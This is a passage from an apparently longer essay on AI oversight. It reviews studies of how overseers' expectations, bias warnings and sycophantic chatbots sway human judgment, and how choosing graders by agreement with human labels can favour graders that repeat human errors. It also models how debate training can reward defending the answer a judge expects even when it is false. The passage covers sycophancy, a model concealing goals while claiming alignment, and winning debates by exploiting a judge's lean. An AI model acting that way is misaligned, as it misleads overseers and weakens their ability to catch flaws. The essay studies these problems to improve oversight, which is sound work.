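Because of the way Kenton and colleagues reused their debates, their judges also couldn't tell from a debate which answer the model preferred. They saw only two copies of the model arguing for opposite answers. A human overseer would often know the model's preference. If the manager read a debate about a program that an AI system had written, she could assume that the system would call its own work sound, even if one of its copies argued otherwise.

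Recchia and colleagues call this influence *implicit consultancy*. An overseer who knows what the model has claimed, or thinks she can guess, has in effect consulted it before the oversight method begins. In their main example, a person must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. She can predict that the model will make this claim, and she may be inclined to believe it because the model has been right about many other things. Her employer may also hope the claim is true.

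Giving weight to a predicted answer can be reasonable. If GPT-4 answers about three-quarters of legal questions correctly, a prediction of its answer is some evidence about the law. But if the question is whether a model shares human goals, a model that shares them and a model that is hiding different ones would both be expected to answer yes. That answer is no evidence either way, however accurate the model is about surgery or contracts. An overseer who becomes more confident because of it is wrongly relying on the model's accuracy in other subjects.

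Implicit consultancy is still a hypothesis. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants either read the model's answer or could ask for it, so the results don't show how strongly people react to an answer they have only guessed. Even where the answer can be hidden, hiding it would not help if people could guess it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future experiments show judges the model's usual answer before the debate or other method begins, to stand in for the trust that overseers would already have. A method that works only for judges who have no idea what the model would answer might fail in many cases where people would want to use it.

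## Warnings about bias and the appeal of an AI that agrees

Warning an overseer that an AI system is biased might make her more careful if she trusts it too readily. But warnings about real AI systems are usually vaguer than the exact error rates in the urn experiment. She may learn which way a system is biased, but not how often it is wrong or whether the bias affects her question.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested three such warnings on 2,144 US adults in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant agreed with at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants then discussed one of these claims with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade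 them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen. A second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, so Republicans read about a left-wing slant and Democrats about a right-wing one. A fourth read the same warning as the third, along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw one of him with Trump.

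Participants rated their agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 4, before and after talking to ChatGPT. The figures for the general warning come from a regression that adjusts for topic and initial agreement.

| Warning | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| General | 1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Slanted towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
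| Slanted towards the other party, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

With the strongest warning, the conversation still kept nearly three-quarters of its usual effect, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. That warning also cut the share of people who abandoned the claim altogether from 34% to 22%.

The general warning, which resembles the disclaimers that many AI products carry, had no detectable effect, though the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 17%. Inattention is unlikely to explain this result, since at least 76% of participants in each group could later identify which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned.

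The strongest warning had a somewhat larger effect among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The two party-based warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, which then no longer differed significantly. Strong and weak partisans reacted similarly, as did people who had and had not trusted AI beforehand.

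### How a warning can weaken accurate corrections

ChatGPT had the same instructions in all four groups, so the party-based warnings made people less receptive to a case that most economists would endorse. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more than the others and argued more with ChatGPT, which suggests that they were defending their position rather than ignoring ChatGPT.

Discounting a biased source can still be reasonable. Suppose the manager consults a reviewer she believes is right 80% of the time, for both sound and flawed software. If it rejects a piece, she should put the chance of a flaw at 57%, as the first section showed. She then reads that the reviewer is too strict, and takes this to mean that it rejects 40% of sound work instead of 20%. Of 100 pieces, 75 of them sound, it would reject 30 sound ones and 20 flawed ones. A rejected piece would then be flawed only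 40% of the time, so if accepting a flawed piece is as bad as rejecting a sound one, she should accept it anyway.

Ignoring the reviewer raises her accuracy from 65% to 75% if the warning is true, and lowers it from 80% to 75% if the warning is false. Either way, she misses 20 flaws that the reviewer had found, because she can't tell from the warning which rejections are mistaken. If a missed flaw is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, she should keep acting on the reviewer's rejections even when the warning is true.

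She could avoid this loss by checking the reviewer's reasons, but a warning may make her less open to good ones. The participants who read about ChatGPT's slant could also have judged its arguments on their merits. A skew in its training data had little bearing on whether an argument about tax cuts was sound.

People who read the warnings also seem to have come to distrust ChatGPT as a whole, including claims that the alleged bias could not explain. If a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control, she should find the argument more believable because it goes against the supposed bias, just as a rejection from the manager's lenient reviewer is especially informative. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings' effect persisted when they took into account whether a participant's belief fitted her party's position.

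All the party-based warnings described a bias against the participant's own side. The experiment therefore shows that people discount a system they believe is biased against them, but it did not test whether they would also discount a system they learned was biased in their favour. A manager who reads that her reviewer passes too much work might welcome the information, or she might dismiss it because the reviewer's verdicts have always seemed right to her.

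### What changed when people noticed a bias themselves

Often nobody will warn overseers about bias, so they will have to detect it themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. The researchers produced the slant by adding hidden instructions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, and did not mention bias to participants until the end.

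In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first division, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final one. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 and welfare's by 3.4.

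In the other task, participants gave opinions on little-known policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Chatbots again moved people towards positions their own party usually opposes. Most participants used the chatbot like a search engine and began by asking what the policy was. Few of them would have had settled views beforehand.

Afterwards, 54% of those who had talked to a partisan chatbot said that it was probably or definitely biased. Noticing the bias made no measurable difference to how far they moved towards the chatbot's position. This result seems to conflict with the warning experiment, but the evidence is much weaker because only about 100 people noticed a bias, and they were divided between two parties and two kinds of chatbot. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

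They also could not randomly assign people to notice a bias. When a chatbot argued its side more forcefully, its bias would have been easier to notice, but it would probably also have been more persuasive, which could have hidden any protection that noticing gave. Timing may also matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had a reason to be suspicious from the first message, whereas Fisher and colleagues' participants may have noticed the slant only after absorbing much of what the chatbot told them, or when the researchers asked about it.

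People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI than most were less affected in one comparison, among Democrats discussing conservative policies. Fisher and colleagues suggest that teaching people about AI might help, but they describe this as a hypothesis for further research.

The partisan chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one. They differed more in what they emphasised about the budget, with the conservative one stressing security and the liberal one fairness. This kind of slant is hard to detect because each statement may be reasonable and the bias may lie in what the system leaves out. A lenient reviewer could mislead the manager by describing a program's strengths accurately and never mentioning how it handles errors.

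### When agreement looks like neutrality

People seem particularly unlikely to recognise a bias that favours their own view. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Participants rated a chatbot as unbiased if it validated their beliefs and as highly biased if it challenged them.

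Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes a series of experiments. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that was told to affirm their perspective, told to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used newer models from several companies.

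Each of these chatbots took its side because of the participant's opinion, not the evidence. A supporter and an opponent of gun control could therefore hear opposite arguments and both consider their chatbot unbiased. A validating chatbot, like the echoing adviser in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, agrees with people whether or not they are right.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion in advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real dispute from their past with an AI system over eight rounds. The system either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done, and people often called the endorsing system "objective", "fair" or "honest". In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where users of an online forum had judged the person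 asking for advice to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a single reply that either took their side or did not.

The endorsing replies made people more certain that they were in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. The effect was larger for people who considered the adviser objective. This is a concern with any evaluator that adapts to its user, because an overseer is likely to give most weight to the opinion she considers impartial.

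People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), about 290 people rated chatbots on traits such as uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. Their ratings of the more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that most people could tell whether a political chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them, although some did not notice a disagreement, perhaps because the chatbots were respectful. Most people evidently notice when a system agrees with them, but they fail to treat this agreement as a possible bias.

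People may also fail to consider sycophancy unless somebody raises the subject. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots differed, without suggesting that they did, most participants could not distinguish their response styles. They rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. But when the interviewers asked about overly agreeable chatbots in everyday life, many described systems that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. The study was small, but its problem-solving tasks are closer to the manager's work than conversations about gun control or a quarrel with a friend.

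Given this pattern, a general reminder about bias might lead the manager to doubt her strict reviewer but not her lenient one. No experiment described here tested this directly. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results give some evidence against a large effect. Their general warning did not noticeably weaken ChatGPT's influence, even though ChatGPT always argued against what the participant believed. Telling the manager specifically that the lenient reviewer tends to agree with whatever the user seems to expect would at least direct her attention to the right problem.

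### How sycophantic are ordinary assistants?

Many of these experiments used systems instructed to be sycophantic, and some of the instructions were so extreme that no developer would knowingly sell a software reviewer that followed them. The strongest version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, told the assistant to agree with a user's answer even if it had doubts, and to back down whenever the user objected.

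Ordinary assistants show a milder form of the same tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an assistant without special instructions was more likely to agree than disagree with users in all 30 decision tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Their comparison covered personal advice, so it does not show how often the same models would approve faulty code.

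The effects of this default behaviour are less consistent. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. People found the ordinary chatbot about as attractive and enjoyable as the validating one. But *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, a validating version of GPT-4o made people's views on gun control significantly more extreme, by 2.7 percentage points, while ordinary GPT-4o did not.

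The validating chatbots made views more extreme mainly by supplying one-sided facts. When Rathje and colleagues removed the facts and left only validation or disagreement, the two kinds of chatbot no longer differed in how extreme they made people's views. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and a flattering tone affected them less. A reviewer with a neutral tone could therefore still mislead the manager by choosing which facts to report.

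### Being persuaded by a system and choosing to use it

A system can influence people who do not like it. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the challenging chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain even though people considered them highly biased. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants knew that a reply came from an AI system, while others thought a person had written it. Those who attributed it to AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but its effect on their judgment of the dispute was no weaker.

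A persuasive AI system does little good if the people it would have corrected avoid it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning made participants somewhat less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.2 standard deviations. If a warning only made an overseer harder to persuade during one conversation, she could still reconsider the evaluator's arguments later. If it also made her stop consulting the evaluator, she would miss its accurate corrections on every later question.

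Most researchers have measured whether people want to use a system again, not which system they choose. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones and, in the live conversations, were 13% more inclined to use the endorsing system again. However, each person had used only one system, so these ratings do not show which of the two they would have chosen. Hall and Hart's participants also used only one chatbot each. Those who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed it more and wanted to use it again, although those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more.

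Rathje and colleagues report that people consistently chose agreeing chatbots over disagreeing ones. That comparison alone cannot show whether people were seeking agreement or avoiding an unpleasant opponent. But most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* chose the sycophantic system even when a neutral one was also available. The order in which they tried the three systems did not significantly affect their choice.

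People who chose the sycophantic system were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often called its advice the most objective. So people who preferred agreement after trying all three systems did not necessarily mistake it for better advice. They may have wanted a pleasant conversation, which is a poor reason to choose a software reviewer, though a sensible one for choosing a companion.

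Some people still value sycophancy after they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' accounts of ChatGPT. Some wrote that its approval had become meaningless because it would validate any position, and others lost confidence in their work when they realised its praise was flattery. But some were grateful for the support and credited it with improving their mental health.

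People also tend to favour agreement when they compare AI responses. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons in which people had picked the better of two responses. People were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. They were choosing between answers, not between systems to consult. But developers train models on such choices, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites this work when it attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to that training. A manager might therefore get a sycophantic reviewer without ever choosing one, because of what other people preferred.

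## Choosing an automated grader by its agreement with human grades

Developers who use language models to grade other models' outputs usually choose a grader by comparing its labels with people's. People label a sample of outputs, several candidate graders label the same sample, and the developers keep the grader whose labels agree most with theirs.

*Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) describes a typical case. Two native speakers of Luxembourgish each spent six hours deciding which of 500 automatically labelled sentences were good enough for a dataset. They agreed on 414 and settled the other 86 by consensus. The researchers then ran language models on the same sentences to select the model that agreed best with the human decisions. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models on a larger set of 1,994 samples, each labelled by three people.

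### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. It can be high even when a grader detects no faults. If 90 of 100 pieces of software are sound and the manager marks all 100 correctly, a grader that passes everything agrees with her 90% of the time.

*Chance-corrected agreement* allows for the matches that two labellers would produce if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. The most common version for two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

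κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A grader that passes everything would match the manager on 90% of pieces by chance, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The two Luxembourgish speakers agreed on 83% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.66 because they would have agreed on about half by chance.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader's agreement with human grades means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether AI responses broke particular rules. The automated grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models give in when users push back. Its κ was between 0.405 and 0.469 for the grader and only 0.395 between two people, so matching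 human performance was a low standard there.

### How the less accurate grader can win

Neither measure can show whether the human labels are right. Suppose the manager grades 100 pieces of software, half of them flawed, and passes 20 of the flawed ones because she expected them to work. Grader A makes ten mistakes, passing five other flawed pieces and rejecting five sound ones. Grader B passes the same 20 flawed pieces as the manager, plus five more flawed ones.

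| | Accuracy | Agreement with the manager | Kappa with the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 80% | | |
| Grader A | 90% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Grader B | 75% | 95% | 0.88 |

The manager keeps Grader B, which is less accurate than Grader A and less accurate than she is. On a thousand similar pieces, it would make 250 mistakes where Grader A would make 100. Kappa doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for chance matches, and Grader B matches her by making the same mistakes.

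When there are only two possible labels, every shared error removes a disagreement that would have counted against the grader:

disagreements = her errors + the grader's errors − 2 × shared errors.

This gives 20 + 10 − 0 = 30 disagreements for Grader A and 20 + 25 − 40 = 5 for Grader B. On the pieces the manager got wrong, a grader can agree with her only by being wrong too. If Grader B had repeated only eight of her mistakes and made 17 others, it would still have agreed with her on 71 pieces, one more than Grader A. A grader that was wrong a quarter of the time, for reasons unrelated to hers, would repeat about five of her mistakes.

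If the pattern of errors stayed the same, marking more software would only make her more certain to choose Grader B. This doesn't depend on her enjoying agreement or seeking confirmation, because the scoring method itself favours the grader that agrees with her.

If the errors were unrelated, Grader A would agree with the manager on about 74 pieces and Grader B on about 65, so the test would still rank the graders correctly, as it does for advisers. Random carelessness in human labels therefore does much less harm than a shared expectation.

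High agreement can also hide a systematic error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared a sycophancy grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people. Kappa was 0.84, but in all 24 disagreements the grader flagged sycophancy where the majority did not. The grader would therefore overstate how common sycophancy is, and grading more responses would not correct this.

Developers can introduce such a lean by putting labelled examples in a grader's instructions to teach it their standards. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples skewed towards acceptance raised a grader's acceptance rate 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus on two sets of questions, but examples skewed towards rejection barely changed it. Three-quarters of the manager's software is sound, so a random selection of her past marks would be mostly passes and might make a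 grader too lenient.

### What nine developers did when they chose graders

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners choose and revise graders. The practitioners had all built products with language models, and each used a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5 extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

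EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest criteria that participants could edit, such as a limit on the number of names. It then produced several candidate graders for each criterion, some written as code and others as instructions to a language model. Meanwhile, participants marked outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen kept the candidate whose decisions to pass or reject outputs best matched the participants' marks.

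Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by marking. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Several wanted to change earlier marks. Another marked outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing the outputs were bad.

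Some of this drift is learning, since nobody can list every failure in advance. But relaxing a rule after seeing that a model often breaks it may also lower the standard to the model's level. The task had no independently checked answers, so the study can't show which happened. In either case, a sample marked under changing standards is a poor target for a grader unless someone re-marks the early items.

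When participants saw the chosen graders' results for all 100 outputs, eight of the nine looked mainly at outputs that a grader had rejected. This would reveal false alarms but not missed flaws, so a manager who did the same would find the strict reviewer's mistakes and overlook the lenient one's.

Participants rated whether the graders matched their marks on a seven-point scale, giving answers from 1 to 6 with an average of 3.8. Shankar and colleagues also tested the selection method on outputs they had marked themselves. For information extracted from medical conversations, the selected graders caught only a third of the bad outputs. For product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but rejected 39% of the good ones. The closest match among several candidates can therefore still be a poor grader. The study had only nine participants and used models that are now old, but the difficulty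 of settling on criteria doesn't depend on the model.

### Correcting the human labels

Human labels often contain enough errors to affect the choice of grader. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined. Over two-thirds of the labels that a language model marked as wrong with more than 95% confidence were wrong.

Researchers often recheck the items on which a model and the human labels disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for two OpenAI models and found that annotators had made the mistake in 28.6% of o3-mini's apparent errors and 41.9% of GPT-4o's. It did not recheck items on which the model and the labels agreed, on the grounds that these were probably easier and shared mistakes would be rare.

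The manager needs to find the mistakes she shares with a grader. If she rechecks each grader's disagreements with her and corrects only that grader's score, Grader A rises from 70% to 90%, but Grader B stays at 95% and still scores higher. She should instead recheck every piece on which either grader disagrees with her, at most 35 in all, and score both graders against the corrected labels. Grader A's disagreements include all 20 of her mistakes, so correcting them would lower Grader B's score to 75%. This works only because Grader A doesn't share her mistakes.

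*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a pooled check of this kind. Two people re-judged only the items on which the original label and two language models did not all agree, so they would have missed any error that all three shared.

Rechecking only disagreements also inflates the agreement figure, because each correction can only bring the human label closer to the grader's. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.91 after such a review of 138 responses. The researchers first labelled the responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, so the agreement before the review would have better measured how well the grader matched independent human judgment.

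### When more than one label is reasonable

For matters of taste, human labels determine the correct grade. If a company wants to know which of two logos its customers prefer, a grader that predicts their choices is accurate by definition. The two-grader example, by contrast, assumes that each piece of software is sound or flawed regardless of what the manager thinks. Many real grading tasks, such as deciding whether an answer is helpful or a comment is offensive, fall between these two cases.

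An automated grader sometimes disagrees with a human because it is stricter. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had graders check whether sources supported the claims in AI-generated answers. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, and the researchers attribute this to the model applying a stricter rule about overstatement. A developer who chose a grader by its agreement with that annotator would count this strictness against GPT-5.2, even if the rule was sensible.

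Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that agreement can mislead even when the human graders make no mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 comments are borderline, so that "offensive" and "inoffensive" are both reasonable labels, and human graders who must choose one choose "inoffensive". One automated grader labels all 70 clear comments correctly but calls the borderline ones offensive, so it agrees with people on 70 comments. Another gets ten clear comments wrong but calls the borderline ones inoffensive, so it agrees on 90. Choosing by agreement favors the second grader, even though only it makes real mistakes, because it labels the borderline comments as people do.

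Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models on offensive online comments. The usual method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels. The researchers recommend letting raters choose every label they consider reasonable, which would separate real errors from different choices between equally reasonable labels.

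### Evidence that graders share errors

Most datasets lack the correct answers needed to count how often graders repeat human mistakes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checked this on one set of images with known answers. Its test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how well the three labels then agree. A model passes if researchers can be statistically confident that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. The method extends *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which required the same people to label every item.

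People labelled 94% of the images correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate graders when human labels are mostly right. The evidence is weaker for tasks where people share a misleading expectation, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with people.

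Models often fail the test. Across 20 datasets, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best instructions. The result depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a grader that passed on one task needs a new test for another. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice, but they advise against using the test where people barely agree with one another, because even random labels can pass there.

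Two more papers give evidence that automated graders share errors with one another. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested graders of answers to riddles from different cultures. The graders agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, yet they shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels that other models had produced. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote among them could have caught those.

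*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. Averaging ten such graders reduces random error only about as much as averaging 3.5 independent ones.

Adding graders can therefore make the manager too confident in her own labels. Suppose one of her labels has an 80% chance of being right, and each of three graders would confirm a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If the graders err independently and all three confirm the label, the chance that it is right rises to 99%. If a shared bias makes them confirm a wrong label 90% of the time too, the chance stays at 80% however many graders confirm the label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse this problem mathematically and show that asking for a fresh label can sometimes help where repeated checks of the existing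 label cannot. Their method can also refer a case to an arbiter.

### What other labellers and experts add

Having several people label independently can cancel out one person's mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If two such people joined the manager in marking the 100 pieces, Grader A would agree with the majority on about 80 pieces and Grader B on about 79. The gap is small because the manager's vote still favours Grader B, which shares her mistakes. If three such people marked the pieces without her, the figures would be about 82 and 70.

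These gains depend on the labellers working separately. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the labellers discussed conflicting cases before finalising their labels, so the labels were not independent. Their remaining disagreements were still informative, because the grader matched the majority on 93% of items where all three labellers agreed but only 79% where they split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that divide people, which suggests that many of these disagreements reflect unclear cases.

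Colleagues who share the manager's training and expectations may make the same mistakes, and a majority vote would then confirm those mistakes. Detecting them requires someone who knows more, or a check that doesn't depend on opinion, such as running the software.

An automated grader can look better when it is checked against lay people's grades than against experts'. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health. It agreed with lay people 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 64% of the time and with clinical psychologists 60%. The experts agreed with one another more often, at 75% and 72%. They objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 overlooked, and they often preferred short, clear answers where GPT-4 favoured detail. GPT-4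 is an old model, and the gap between lay and expert agreement amounts to only four or five questions in each field.

A non-expert can check the grader on some technical tasks. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a grader of answers to medical questions agreed with a non-expert on 96.5% of 200 responses, and no clinician reviewed the labels. The grader was given the correct answer, so it mainly had to check whether a response meant the same thing. Agreement with a non-expert is reasonable evidence for that narrow task, but not for a grader that must determine the correct medical answer itself.

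Expert labels are expensive, but a small number can be enough to choose between graders that differ as much as Grader A and Grader B. If an expert correctly marked 50 pieces chosen at random from software like the manager's, Grader A would have about a 95% chance of scoring higher than Grader B. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each grader's accuracy and find the mistakes that graders share. The manager had planned to mark 50 pieces herself, and having an expert mark that many instead would make her choice much more reliable.

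## What a judge's expectations do to debate and to training on human choices

A developer who keeps one grader applies one set of human labels to thousands of later cases. Training on a judge's verdicts has a wider effect, because after she stops judging, the system keeps doing whatever won her approval. What it learns depends less on how often she is right overall than on where she goes wrong. A small model with made-up numbers can show the difference.

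### A judge who leans towards the answer she expects

The model uses signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose the manager reads a debate about whether a program is sound. The model represents her overall impression as a number, which is higher the more the arguments seemed to favour a pass. The number averages 0.75 when the program is sound and −0.75 when it is flawed, but it varies because debaters sometimes argue badly and she sometimes misreads them. It follows a normal distribution around each average with a standard deviation of 1, so the two averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart.

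A neutral judge passes the program if her impression is above zero. She is right 77% of the time, whether the program is sound or flawed. The manager expects a pass, so she might accept a weaker case for one and pass anything above −0.5. Her threshold then has a *lean* of 0.5 towards the answer she expects. If *L* is the lean and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, then

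chance of being right when the expected answer is true = Φ(0.75 + *L*)

chance of being right when it is false = Φ(0.75 − *L*).

The last column of the table assumes that her expectations are right in 75% of cases.

| Lean | Right when the expected answer is true | Right when it is false | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 50% | 82% |
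| 0.92 | 95% | 43% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 23% | 80% |

With a lean of 0.5, the manager makes fewer mistakes than the neutral judge, about 180 in 1,000 debates compared with 227, but she passes more flawed programs, 100 compared with 57. She does better on sound programs, where her expectation would have been right even without a debate, and worse on the flawed ones that oversight is meant to catch.

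Her overall accuracy stays at 82% as the lean grows from 0.5 to 0.92, while the share of flawed programs she catches falls from 60% to 43%. A department that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice this drop. When the program is flawed, the two debaters are equally likely to win at a lean of 0.75, and above that the debater defending the program is more likely to win.

A lean that large need not be a bias. An ideal Bayesian judge, who gives her prior and the evidence exactly the weight they deserve, has a lean of

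*L* = ln(prior odds) ÷ 1.5.

This is 0.73 for the manager's prior of 75%, just below the point where the false side becomes more likely to win than the honest side, and 0.92 for a prior of 80%, which is above that point. If the judge's expectations are right in 80% of cases, she gives the right verdict 85% of the time, and no other way of using the same evidence would do better. But when the program is flawed, the debater who calls it sound beats the honest one in 57% of debates.

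The less informative the debates are, the weaker an expectation can be and still have this effect. The ideal judge would need a prior of 88% if the debates separated the two averages by 2 standard deviations, but only 62% if they separated them by 1.

These figures apply when a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed flaw is three times as bad, the manager's ideal lean falls to zero. If it is worse than that, she should lean towards rejection.

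Judges in the COVID-19 study kept 85% of their right first answers and corrected 45% of their wrong ones. In the model, these percentages correspond to averages about 0.9 standard deviations apart and a lean of about 0.6 towards the first answer. The lean is more than half the distance between the averages, so the false side won more often than not when the first answer was wrong. But the lean is also almost exactly the ideal one, since 63% of the first answers were right. On this reading, it was reasonable on average for the judges to favour their first answers as much as they did.

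Carro and colleagues' participants had a lean of about 0.8 on debates that were about as informative. Their average confidence of 58% would have justified a lean of only about 0.4, and most of their first answers were wrong. Both fits are rough and assume that debates are equally informative whether the judge starts out right or wrong, which may not be true of claims that mislead people at first.

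### What debate training rewards

Debate training rewards a system for winning. Suppose the system knows that a program is flawed, can guess that the manager expects a pass, and may choose which verdict to defend against an equally able opponent. With a lean of 0.5, the true verdict wins 60% of the time and the false one 40%. That 20-point advantage, down from 55 points before a neutral judge, means training would still favor honesty but would need more debates to learn it. With a lean of 0.92, the false verdict wins 57% of the time, so the system does better by defending the flawed program.

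A system that adapted fully to the ideal judge with an 80% prior would therefore always give the answer she expects. It would be right in 80% of cases, as often as the judge would be if she ignored the debates and followed her expectation. A system that adapted fully to the neutral judge would always tell the truth. The neutral judge would therefore train the more accurate system, even though that judge is right in 77% of debates and the ideal judge in 85%.

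This result depends on the strong assumptions that the system knows both the truth and what the judge expects, and that training finds the strategy that wins most often. A system that could not tell what the judge expected would have less to exploit. The model also assumes a fixed distance between the averages, although training changes how well both sides argue.

The rules may let both debaters choose their answers. If the debaters have learned that the expected answer wins, they may both give it, and the judge will hear no case against it.

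### Critics and preference comparisons

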